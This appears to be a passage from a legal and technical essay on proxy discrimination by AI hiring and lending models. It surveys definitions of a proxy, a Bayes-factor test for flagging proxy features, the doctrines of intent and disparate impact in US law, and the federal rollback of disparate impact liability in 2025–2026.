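Few people would defend the college as a measure of loyalty. Lenders have a much better argument for considering how long an applicant has been borrowing, because a long record gives them more evidence about repayment. But the length of the record also tracks age, since a 25-year-old cannot have borrowed for thirty years. The definitions also differ on whether this feature is a proxy, but the split is not the same as for the college.

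| Definition | Women's college, for sex | Length of credit history, for age |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Proxy, though the correlation is low | Proxy |
| Datta and colleagues | Not by itself, as most women studied elsewhere | Closer to one, as each gives a fair idea of the other |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Proxy, if someone labels it as one | Proxy, if someone labels it as one |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Depends on why it predicts staying | Proxy so far as it predicts repayment only through age |
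| Weerts and colleagues | Has the required link | Probably lacks it, as older people can have short histories too |

Datta and colleagues require a proxy to be nearly interchangeable with the protected trait, and credit history comes closer to that than the college does. The British courts consider whether the criterion also disadvantages anyone outside the protected group. A lender that penalises short credit histories disadvantages young people, but also a 60-year-old who immigrated recently, so it would probably face a claim of indirect discrimination, which it could try to justify.

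Insurers' use of credit information raises the same difficulty with race. As Prince and Schwarcz explain, this information predicts claims, and minority and low-income customers disproportionately have low scores. Critics call it a proxy for race and income. Prince and Schwarcz think much of the available evidence suggests instead that it predicts claims because it measures how careful people are. But the words "at least in part" in their definition make it hard to rule out a feature that predicts claims for both reasons. Credit information would still count as a proxy for race if a tenth of its predictive power came from race.

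Datta and colleagues' method detects proxy use and leaves people to judge whether that use is acceptable. They note that US law does not treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies, even when they correlate strongly with race, and that business necessity can excuse the use of other attributes. Tschantz concludes that no single definition of "proxy" is clearly correct and that the term covers several related concerns. A method for eliminating all proxies would have to use an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification. This seems right, and it means that saying a model "uses proxies" conveys very little unless the speaker specifies a definition.

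### Sharma's threshold

Companies that have to approve or reject hundreds of features still need a numerical measure of proxy capacity, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) offers one. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace, funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. Upstart therefore has a commercial interest in a test that lets lenders keep useful features.

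The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as bands of credit-history length, and finds the region with the highest share of people from the protected group. It flags the feature if that share is at least

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the strength of evidence that the company requires. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Before anyone looks at the feature, the odds that a person belongs to the group are π / (1 − π). Learning that the person falls in a region multiplies those odds by the region's Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely group members are than other people to fall there. T is the group's share of a region whose Bayes factor equals B.

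If B = 19 and a group makes up half the population, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 19 to 1, so T is 0.95. For a group that makes up 3%, the odds rise from about 0.031 to about 0.59, so T is about 0.37. A flat threshold of 0.95 would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for the smaller group, so hardly any feature would count as a proxy for it.

All 40 people who list the women's college are women, so the share is 1.00. This is above the threshold of 0.95, and the test flags the college. Because a small group can reach a high share by chance, Sharma recommends a cautious lower estimate of the share. The paper's method gives about 0.953 for 40 graduates out of 40, which is just above the threshold. For 20 out of 20 it gives about 0.91, so the test would not flag the college even though it reveals sex perfectly.

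Searching for the most revealing region of a feature can catch proxies that average measures miss. Weerts and colleagues examined a well-known set of US census records and found that the association between family relationship and sex was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people recorded as "Husband" were men. Sharma's test flags that value. In one of Sharma's simulations, 91% of people in one region of a feature belonged to the group, but the feature's overall correlation with membership was 0.02.

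The company chooses B, and that choice matters as much as the formula. Sharma mostly uses 19 but switches to 3 in an example about education. People without a high-school diploma were disproportionately from the census category "some other race", which made up 11.7% of the sample. The category's cautious share of people without a diploma was 0.29, above the threshold of 0.28, so the test flagged education. With B = 19, the threshold would have been about 0.72 and education would have passed.

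Sharma suggests that companies set B by looking at features already agreed to be acceptable, such as credit scores. This is practical but somewhat circular, because the industry's existing habits then help decide what counts as a proxy. If a flagged feature predicts well, Sharma prefers adjusting it to deleting it. For example, a lender could cap the length of credit history so that very long histories no longer identify older applicants but short and medium ones remain distinct.

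### Why deleting the trait leaves its proxies

Deleting the protected trait from the data often fails to prevent discrimination because other features already contain the same information, a problem called redundant encoding. In the invented staff records, giving weight to the women's college doesn't improve predictions when the program has each person's sex. Once the company deletes the sex column, the college becomes a proxy for sex that helps predict departures (50% staying against 55%), and the program will tend to mark it down.

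Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination is inevitable when a protected trait predicts the outcome and no available data measures the reason more directly. Removing the obvious proxies leads the program to less obvious ones. An insurer's program without genetic test results or family history might infer the same risk from television habits, spending or location. But they note that if a trait predicts only because it tracks something measurable, such as college graduation, giving the program that measurement reduces the need for a proxy. They also suggest that companies collect data on protected traits, since without it nobody can check for proxies.

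Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use logic instead of statistics to define a proxy as a feature whose value, once learned, reveals the protected trait in some context. In the German credit records they use, no single woman had applied for a car loan. A rule that approves single people who want a car loan doesn't include sex, but in those records it approves only men. They prove that wherever such a proxy exists, one can construct two decision rules that treat every real applicant identically, even though only one relies on the protected trait. The German example is probably an accident of the sample, since single women do take out car loans, but the proof still shows why checking whether a rule includes sex can't settle whether it discriminates by sex.

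A ready-made language model does not retrain when an employer removes names and pronouns from résumés, so it does not search for substitutes in the way Prince and Schwarcz describe. It reads whatever is left with the associations it already has. Deletion can work if very little is left, as it did for ethnicity in the Singapore experiment, but an employer may have good reason to read some of what the researchers removed there. An employer who wants to remove only the proxies has to know which features they are, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls the definition of a proxy for race "far from obvious".

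### Many weak cues in free text

Sharma's test examines one feature at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can each stay below the threshold and still reveal the trait together. Weerts and colleagues call such a combination a complex proxy and a single-feature proxy a simple one. Their example is a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. Attendance alone may now reveal little about sex, and age alone also reveals little, but someone who attended and is old enough to have done so before the school admitted girls must be a man. With only two columns, an analyst can reasonably hope to notice this, combine them into a new column and test that.

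A free-text résumé has no fixed columns, and its details can combine in an enormous number of ways. Suppose that 70 of the 500 women and 30 of the 500 men mention a certain hobby. Women are then 70% of those who mention it, and the Bayes factor is about 2.3, well below 19. Suppose an applicant mentions four hobbies with this same split. If the hobbies are independent among women and among men, their Bayes factors multiply to about 30, and the probability that the applicant is a woman is about 0.97. The four hobbies together would therefore fail the test that each one passes alone. Real hobbies overlap, so it would usually take more than four, but a page of text contains many more cues than that.

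It is also harder to test whether a model uses writing style as a proxy. Weerts and colleagues expect that an auditor could detect a model that marks résumés down for the word "women's", because the auditor can remove the word. To test for writing style, the auditor would need a version of the same letter that reads as a man's but is otherwise identical, and it is unclear what that version would look like. Researchers have tried something similar with dialect, but a combination of twenty small stylistic details has no obvious opposite.

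Sharma proposes extending the test to language models by treating the entire text as one feature. A separate program would estimate from the text how likely the writer is to belong to a protected group. If the probability were too high, another program would rewrite the text before the model processed it, perhaps by removing references to the group or changing the dialect to a standard one. Sharma admits that nobody has extensively checked whether such rewriting preserves the meaning. A more basic problem for hiring is that ordinary résumés often reveal sex. The program might flag hundreds of the employer's 1,000 applicants, and the employer would still not know whether sex had changed the model's answer for any of them.

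## Intentional discrimination when a model makes the choice

Even if the women's college is a proxy for sex, an employer who rejects its graduates has not necessarily committed disparate treatment, which under US law generally also depends on why the employer used that feature. Courts have always looked for the reason in what people thought and wrote, but the employer with the five-year question has a program decide whom to reject.

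The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds only governments. Title VII covers private employers, and a city police department is subject to both. The two bodies of law treat intent differently.

### Three ways to prove it against a government

McMahon decided the humanities grants case on explicit classification, the simplest of the three routes she listed. That route does not require a plaintiff to prove hostility.

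Officials can also discriminate intentionally by applying a neutral rule unequally. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building. The city's supervisors refused permits to Yick Wo and about 200 other Chinese applicants, but granted them to about 80 people who were not Chinese. A language model is unlikely to cause this kind of violation by itself, because every applicant gets the same question, but the people using it could. If recruiters at a police department overruled the model's "No" for 90 of the 200 men who received one, but for only 10 of the 300 women, their overrides would closely resemble San Francisco's permit decisions.

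The remaining route is to show that officials adopted a neutral rule for a discriminatory purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. failed a test of verbal skill more often than white applicants did. The Supreme Court upheld the test because unequal results alone do not establish a discriminatory purpose. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) made that purpose harder to prove. Massachusetts gave veterans lifetime priority for civil-service jobs when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The legislators almost certainly foresaw that this would favor men, but the Court held that foreseeing the harm to women was not enough. They must have acted at least partly "because of" that harm, not merely "in spite of" it.

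Officials rarely admit to such a purpose. *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), about a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing, therefore lists circumstantial evidence that courts can consider:

- how unequal the effects are
- the history behind the decision and the events just before it
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the considerations that usually matter
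- what the decision-makers said and wrote at the time

If this evidence shows that race was one motive, the government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. The plaintiffs in *Arlington Heights* lost before reaching that stage because they failed to prove that race was a motive.

This evidence concerns the people who wrote the question, whether they dropped a working test to adopt it, and what they told each other about it, so none of it requires looking inside a model.

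### Pretext and but-for cause under Title VII

An applicant suing a private employer may have direct evidence, such as an email with the words "no more women". If she doesn't, she can use the steps in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). She first shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and was rejected while the employer kept looking for people with her qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting her. She then has to show that this reason is a pretext, a false explanation that hides discrimination. She might point out that the employer changed its explanation or hired a man with the same supposed defect. A jury that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

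In the Supreme Court case *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, questioned whether courts should keep using these steps.

A language model makes pretext harder to show. An employer that rejects a woman can say it did so because the model predicted she would leave, and that may be true. Many courts accept a reason that the employer honestly believed, even if it was mistaken, so proving the model wrong about her does not prove that the employer lied. A recruiter who gave the same reason would have to explain under oath what the belief was based on and why they did not believe the same of a man with a similar work history, but an employer that relied on the model can say it does not know.

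The applicant can respond by rerunning the decision. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that human cognition is "the original black box", whereas anyone with access to an algorithm can change an input and run it again. They make the point about disparate impact, but a rerun would also help with a claim of intentional discrimination. If the model answers "Yes" after the résumé is changed to read as a man's, sex probably affected the answer, though this doesn't show what the employer knew.

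Title VII forbids an employer to treat someone worse because of sex, so how much a changed answer proves depends on what "because of" means. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) interpreted those words as requiring but-for causation, which a court tests by changing one thing at a time and asking whether the outcome changes. Sex does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. A 1991 amendment is more generous to plaintiffs, letting them establish a violation by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", although they cannot get damages if the employer proves it would have rejected them anyway.

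The *Bostock* test closely resembles a trait-swap test, but a changed answer may not prove the whole claim, because courts usually treat causation and intent as separate parts of disparate treatment. On the facts the Court assumed in *Bostock*, the employers had knowingly fired people for being gay or transgender, so the Court did not need to consider an outcome that depended on sex without anyone realising.

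### Neutral words chosen for their effect

Someone who deliberately uses a proxy for a trait cannot defend the choice by saying that the rule never names the trait. In 1910 Oklahoma introduced a literacy test for voters and exempted people who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866 and their descendants. This grandfather clause did not mention race, but very few Black Americans could vote on that date, four years before the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited racial restrictions on voting. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court could find no reason for choosing the date except to evade the amendment, and struck the clause down.

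Oklahoma tried again with a law that registered existing voters automatically and gave most others twelve days to register or lose the vote permanently. The Court struck that down too, in *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), saying that the amendment "nullifies sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination."

*Guinn* was an easy case because the date had no use except to discriminate. A rule against graduates of women's colleges would be almost as easy to challenge. The five-year question is much harder to challenge this way because employers do want people to stay, and courts are slow to infer a hidden reason for a criterion when they see an ordinary one.

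*Hernandez v. New York* (1991) is an example of that caution. A prosecutor removed Latino jurors who spoke Spanish, saying he doubted they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. The Court accepted this explanation as race-neutral, although the criterion was likely to remove more Latinos than other people. Justice O'Connor wrote separately that a reason can be lawful "[n]o matter how closely tied or significantly correlated to race" it is. The use of a proxy is evidence of intent only if someone chose it because it would exclude a particular group.

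The current federal government accepts that principle and uses it against diversity programmes. Under guidance that the Justice Department announced in July 2025 for recipients of federal money, neutral criteria are unlawful proxies when an organisation adopts them to favour or disfavour people by race or sex. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025), the guidance discourages hiring criteria such as "lived experience" and "cultural competence", and covers practices that lawyers had previously understood to be legal. The government could therefore accuse an employer of intentional discrimination for asking a model to score applicants for lived experience, regardless of how the model responds.

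### The employer asks for the trait

Suppose an employer prompts a model with "Is this applicant a woman? Yes or no." and rejects everyone who gets a "Yes". A woman who sues has to prove that the employer used this prompt and acted on the answers, but not that anyone disliked women. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men into their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found disparate treatment even though the average was accurate.

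An employer that tells a model to reject women is discriminating intentionally, which is illegal under settled law, apart from a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require one sex. Using a model doesn't change this, since a clerk with a checklist could have applied the same rule. The best evidence of intent is the prompt, which the employer may have saved and the model's provider may have logged. If both copies are gone, the results might be enough, because there are few innocent explanations for rejecting 490 of 500 women and 15 of 500 men.

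The law is less clear when an organisation feeds the trait into a learned system without a rule for using it. The Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements on Facebook. Its disparate treatment claim, described in a department release reprinted by Corridor News, alleged that Meta intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on them. No court ruled on that theory, because Meta settled in 2022 and agreed to stop using one of its tools for housing advertisements by the end of the year.

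### The employer asks a vague question and hopes

Masking is as unlawful as explicit discrimination. If the employer picked the five-year question because it expected the model to reject women, *Guinn* and *Feeney* both support liability, but the plaintiff has to prove that purpose. Páez (2021) considers the similar case of an algorithm that someone deliberately trained to be biased. He notes that a plaintiff needs either direct evidence of unlawful classification or circumstantial evidence that discrimination was the main cause of the decision, and he thinks both are hard to get.

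A careful employer might leave little evidence except traces of testing its question. Suppose it tried three prompts on the same 50 résumés and kept the one that rejected the most women, even though another better predicted who had stayed in the past. Those trial runs would be strong evidence under either *Arlington Heights* or the pretext step. So would a message complaining about maternity leave the week before the employer adopted the question. Without such evidence, a rerun could show that the model used applicants' sex, but not that anyone had wanted it to.

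An employer might also hope that a model will discriminate against women, but the model might ignore sex. A rejected woman would then probably have no good claim, because changing her sex would not have changed the answer, even if the employer's messages showed that it meant to discriminate.

### The employer does not know

This is probably the most common situation, and *Mobley v. Workday* shows how a court is likely to handle it. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers. He got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

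In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the judge accepted that the software could plausibly infer Mobley's race and age from his listed degree from a historically Black college and his graduation year of 1995. The judge still dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged specific facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. His disparate impact claims went ahead. Workday's lawyer had acknowledged that an employer using the tools could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening.

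In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor, intending to get someone fired, files a report that leads an unbiased manager to fire them. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory. The theory seems to fit a manager who trusts a biased model, but it depends on the supervisor's motive, and a model that outputs "No" has no obvious equivalent.

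*Davis* and *Feeney* make a constitutional claim almost impossible for the plaintiff to win. A Title VII claim has a slightly better chance, because some courts have applied disparate treatment to unconscious bias. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a federal appeals court said that an employee could win if her supervisor rated her lower because of unthinking racial stereotypes. The Supreme Court has never considered a case in which a model relied on a trait and no human knew. Under the usual understanding, though, the plaintiff has no claim of disparate treatment however good her rerun is, because no one had a discriminatory intent for the model to conceal.

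### The employer finds out and carries on

Now suppose the employer commissions an audit. The auditors take the 300 rejected women's résumés, change every detail that suggests a woman to one that suggests a man, and run them again. Sixty of the answers change to "Yes", and repeated runs of the original résumés show that this is not random variation. The employer reads the report and keeps using the question.

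The plaintiff can now use the dated audit as evidence of what the employer knew and when, though she may have trouble getting it if the employer's lawyers ordered it and can keep it confidential as legal advice. She must still persuade a court that knowledge amounts to intent.

*Feeney* is the employer's best argument, because the employer can say it kept a useful question in spite of the harm. This argument is strong if the audit found only that 60% of women and 40% of men got a "No", since the employer would then know about as much as the Massachusetts legislators did. But the employer also knows from the reruns that its own procedure rejects 60 women whose résumés would have passed if they had read as men's.

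A hypothetical from *Bostock* supports the plaintiff. An application form has one box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic, and the employer rejects everyone who ticks it without learning which they are. The Court had no doubt that this would violate Title VII, because the employer intentionally set a rule that made hiring depend on race or religion. An employer that keeps using the model after the audit has arguably adopted such a rule. The employer can reply that it adopted only a question about length of service. The plaintiff seems to have the better argument when the reruns are clear, but the law is unsettled.

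A District of Columbia case against Meta raised a similar allegation and left the issue open. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleged that Meta knowingly used an algorithm that steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Williams allowed the case to proceed in July 2025 under the District's own laws. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes her order as accepting both disparate treatment and disparate impact claims. She did reject Meta's argument that the group had failed to allege either, but she analysed only disparate impact and didn't explain how knowing about an algorithm's behaviour would establish intent.

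Unfortunately, this gives employers a reason not to test their models, since not knowing is safer. Fixing the problem can also be risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because so few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

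In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) see the same danger for organisations that choose among models to reduce racial gaps. They point out that a model can rely on proxies for race without any person thinking about race, while someone who picks a fairer model has to think about it. Courts that look for human intent may therefore find it more easily in the choice of a fairer model than in the original discrimination.

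### Whether there can be discrimination without a human intender

Stanford Law School's *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law*, an account of a conference held there in 2026, frames the problem as "Where does intent reside?" Several scholars answer that only people can have intent. In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, Swisher accepts that developers and users may have discriminatory intent but holds that an AI system cannot, so he considers the tests from *Davis* and *Feeney* "essentially useless" against the system itself. He wants legislators to create a new test based on how much a model's output reveals about a protected trait.

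The judge in *Mobley* dismissed the intent claims because Mobley offered no facts about what Workday intended, so a future plaintiff with better facts could still bring such claims. Swisher goes further than the order when he suggests that the judge dismissed them because an algorithm has no intent.

Banks and colleagues call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI. Plaintiffs could try to avoid proving intent by arguing that a model which reconstructs race has made an explicit racial classification, but Banks and colleagues expect courts to reject this argument because the Supreme Court defines classification so formally, and they cite *Hernandez*. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes a worry among scholars that algorithms will be largely immune from disparate treatment claims, because designers seldom intend discrimination and the programs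 often don't take protected traits into account. The point about protected traits is weaker for a language model, which reads whatever the applicant wrote, including words such as "women's" that can indicate sex.

The case for liability starts from the words "because of" in Title VII, which after *Bostock* mean but-for causation. Katie Eyer argued in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* (2021) that this should be the core of disparate treatment, with no separate search for a discriminatory state of mind. On her approach, the 60 women in the audit would have a claim even if their employer had never seen the results. Pauline Kim had earlier relied on another part of Title VII, which forbids employers to "classify" applicants in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of a protected trait. She argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that this directly covers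 biased algorithms.

Some researchers already describe the law in these broader terms. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) gives an example of disparate treatment in which an algorithm includes protected attributes or their proxies and treats groups differently on that basis. This is too broad as a statement of current US law, because *Hernandez* permits a criterion that tracks a trait if nobody chose it for that reason. It is closer to the European rule, under which direct discrimination requires no intent.

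The humanities grants ruling helps this side a little, because Judge McMahon treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. But in that case ChatGPT had explicitly named the traits. If a model answers only "No", without mentioning a group, a court would first have to agree that the answer's statistical dependence on sex counts as a classification.

The strongest argument for liability is a comparison with human staff. If a recruiter rejected those 60 women because of their sex, the company would be liable even if its directors knew nothing about it. If a model gave identical answers for the same underlying reason, then on the conventional view there would be no claim of disparate treatment. The *Mobley* judge objected to a similar result when deciding whether a software vendor could count as an employer's agent, and said that nothing in the statutes distinguishes delegating a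 task to a machine from delegating it to a person, but the same order dismissed the intentional discrimination claims.

Courts will probably follow the conventional view. They have separated purpose from effect for fifty years, and a judge who wants to help the 60 women can point out that disparate impact law exists for cases without intent. But that answer depends on the strength of disparate impact law, which the federal government has been trying to dismantle.

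## Disparate impact: proof from outcomes, and its retreat in federal law

Under disparate impact law, the 60 women whose answers changed when their résumés read as men's would not need the audit, or proof that anyone wanted to reject them. A plaintiff counts how many women and men got a "Yes", and if the gap is large enough, the employer has to defend its question. People can count answers without reading the criterion behind them, so this doctrine is the main legal reply to the concealment argument, at least where an organisation discriminates without knowing it.

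A plaintiff cannot bring a disparate-impact claim under the Constitution, because *Washington v. Davis* requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. The plaintiff needs a statute instead, so the strength of the claim depends on that statute and the people who enforce it.

### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because neither requirement had much to do with job performance and both disproportionately kept Black workers out. The diploma requirement was an explicit rule, but no one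 could have seen what was wrong with it from its wording alone.

*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) extended the doctrine to unwritten criteria. White supervisors, relying on their own judgement, had passed over Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, for promotion four times. The Court allowed a disparate impact claim, partly because employers could otherwise escape *Griggs* by adding a subjective step. A language model's unexplained "No" raises the same kind of problem as the supervisors' unwritten criteria.

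Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991, after a Supreme Court decision had made it easier for employers to win. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, divides the test into three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

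At the second step, an unreadable model is a problem for the employer. The employer needs evidence that the model's answers are related to whether someone stays five years, though it doesn't have to explain why the model printed "No". An employer that never checked the answers against its staff records has very little evidence to offer.

An employer that did check might pass too easily. In the invented staff records used earlier, 60% of men and 50% of women stayed five years. Suppose a model only guessed each applicant's sex and answered "No" to the women. Its answers would still predict who stayed, since the people it passed would stay more often than those it rejected. Barocas and Selbst worried about this in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, arguing that a model that accurately predicts something job-related will usually survive a disparate impact claim. Controlling for sex, as in Prince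 and Schwarcz's test, would catch the sex-guessing model, because its answers would then no longer predict who stayed.

### What a ratio of 0.60 shows

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb for the first step, the agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

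Say that 200 women and 300 men apply for a post and the model answers "Yes" for 60 of the women and 150 of the men. The rates are 30% and 50%, and 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, well below 0.80. (The employer with 1,000 résumés, whose model passed 40% of women and 60% of men, has a ratio of 0.67.)

This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model passed 210 of the 500 applicants, or 42%, so about 84 women would have passed if sex made no difference, but 24 fewer did. Such a count typically varies by five or six by chance, so the shortfall is about 4.4 standard deviations. The Supreme Court has treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

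With a tenth as many applicants, the same ratio would be much weaker evidence. If 6 of 20 women and 15 of 30 men pass, the ratio is still 0.60, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. A small employer could use a badly biased model for years without having enough applicants in any one round to prove the bias.

The ratio can also miss real gaps. If 90% of women and 98% of men pass, the ratio is about 0.92, even though women are rejected five times as often. The guidelines therefore also let agencies look at statistical and practical significance.

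Even a ratio of 0.60 based on thousands of people would not prove that the model used sex. It might have looked only at whether applicants had ever held a job for a long time, as in this breakdown of the same 500 people:

| Work history | Women who got "Yes" | Men who got "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| One long job | 28 of 40 (70%) | 126 of 180 (70%) |
| No long job | 32 of 160 (20%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
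| All applicants | 60 of 200 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Women and men with the same work history do equally well here, so a trait-swap test would find no difference. The employer would still have to justify relying on long job tenure, which people who took time out to raise children are less likely to have.

A model can also discriminate without producing a disparity in pass rates. Suppose the women who apply have stronger histories than the men, and 60% of the women deserve to pass by the employer's own standard, but the model marks them down for being women, so only 50% pass. If 50% of the men also pass, the ratio of the two pass rates is 1.0. Outcome statistics would miss this discrimination, though a trait-swap test might catch it. Disparate impact law avoids the need to read the model's criterion, but it doesn't reveal what that criterion was.

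### Tying the gap to the model

A plaintiff also has to connect the gap to something the defendant did. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas non-profit challenged how a state agency awarded tax credits for low-income housing. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed non-elderly units in areas that were less than 10% white, but only 37.4% in areas that were more than 90% white. The non-profit said this kept Black families in poor neighbourhoods.

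The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It also required plaintiffs to show "robust causality", so that defendants would not be liable for disparities they did not create. The non-profit lost when the case returned to the trial court in 2016, because it had blamed the agency's use of discretion without identifying a specific policy that produced the pattern.

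A language model may make this part of the case easier. When twenty recruiters each use their own discretion, a court may see no common practice. An employer that asks one model the same question about every applicant has a single practice with a start date. If nobody overrules the model's answers, the gap between women's and men's outcomes at that stage equals the gap in those answers.

The employer could argue that its practice is still too vague, since the plaintiff cannot say whether the model's decision depended on the women's college, career breaks or writing style. A provision of the 1991 Act lets the plaintiff challenge the whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". The memorandum that Congress designated as the provision's official history gives the example of a prison system that required guards to meet a minimum height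 and weight. A court could treat those requirements as one practice because both were supposed to measure strength.

A model that combines thousands of cues into one "No" seems to fit the provision well. The provision would also help a plaintiff when recruiters read the model's answer alongside the résumé and nobody can tell how much weight they gave it. But if the employer recorded the model's answers and the recruiters' decisions separately, a court would probably expect the plaintiff to analyse them separately.

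### Finding a less discriminatory alternative

Alternatives are easy to think of with a language model. The employer could reword the question, hide the section on hobbies or switch to another model, and rerun all 500 résumés the same day. If a reworded question passes 42% of women and 46% of men, a ratio of about 0.91, the plaintiff has shown less impact, but she must also show that the new question is equally good at finding people who stay.

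Nobody can tell from the answers alone. The employer knows how long the people it hired stayed, but not how long the people it rejected would have stayed. It could run both questions on the old applications of current and former staff, which the plaintiff doesn't have. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* points out that a model which looks better on the data used to build it may do worse on new applicants. It concludes that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative won't work and that courts also need a standard of reasonableness. But it finds that the mathematical and computational limits on searching for such an alternative are weak.

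### The federal retreat since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability wherever possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order objects to what it calls "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes, and the Justice Department quoted those words when it announced its later opinion on Title VII. An executive order can stop agencies from enforcing a statute, though it cannot repeal the statute itself. The Associated Press reported that in September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

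In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour and national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court had already barred private plaintiffs from suing under those regulations, so only the government could enforce them.

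The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The old regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. Under the Bureau's final rule, published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July, the Act does not provide for disparate impact liability. A lender's use of neutral criteria as proxies for a protected trait still counts as intentional discrimination under the rule.

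Under that rule, masking is still illegal. A lender may not penalise short credit histories in order to avoid young borrowers, but the borrower has to prove that this was the purpose. The rule no longer prohibits unnoticed reliance, so the Bureau has no claim if a model learned the pattern by itself and nobody at the lender noticed. A lender engaged in masking will try to make it look like unnoticed reliance.

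The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on 9 June 2026. It concludes that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII is unconstitutional, and that courts should treat disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" probable intentional discrimination rather than as a separate wrong. It narrows all three steps:

- An employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related.
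- The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and must allege facts supporting this from the start of the case.
- She must also identify an alternative that works just as well. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", she loses.

On this reading, the five-year question would be very hard to challenge. Keeping staff is a valid purpose, and asking how long someone will stay is a plausible way to pursue it. The employer might never have to show that the model's answers predict anything. Any comparison between two untested prompts is also debatable, so the employer would benefit from its own failure to test them.

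The opinion quotes the statute's requirement of a "particular" practice but does not discuss the exception for elements that cannot be separated. Its reasoning about alternatives also seems inconsistent. At one point it limits liability to practices with no plausible connection to the job, but it later says that refusing an equally good alternative can support an inference of discrimination. That inference would be unnecessary if the practice already lacked any plausible connection to the job.

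Other agencies have also retreated from disparate impact. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the civil service, deleted references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations.

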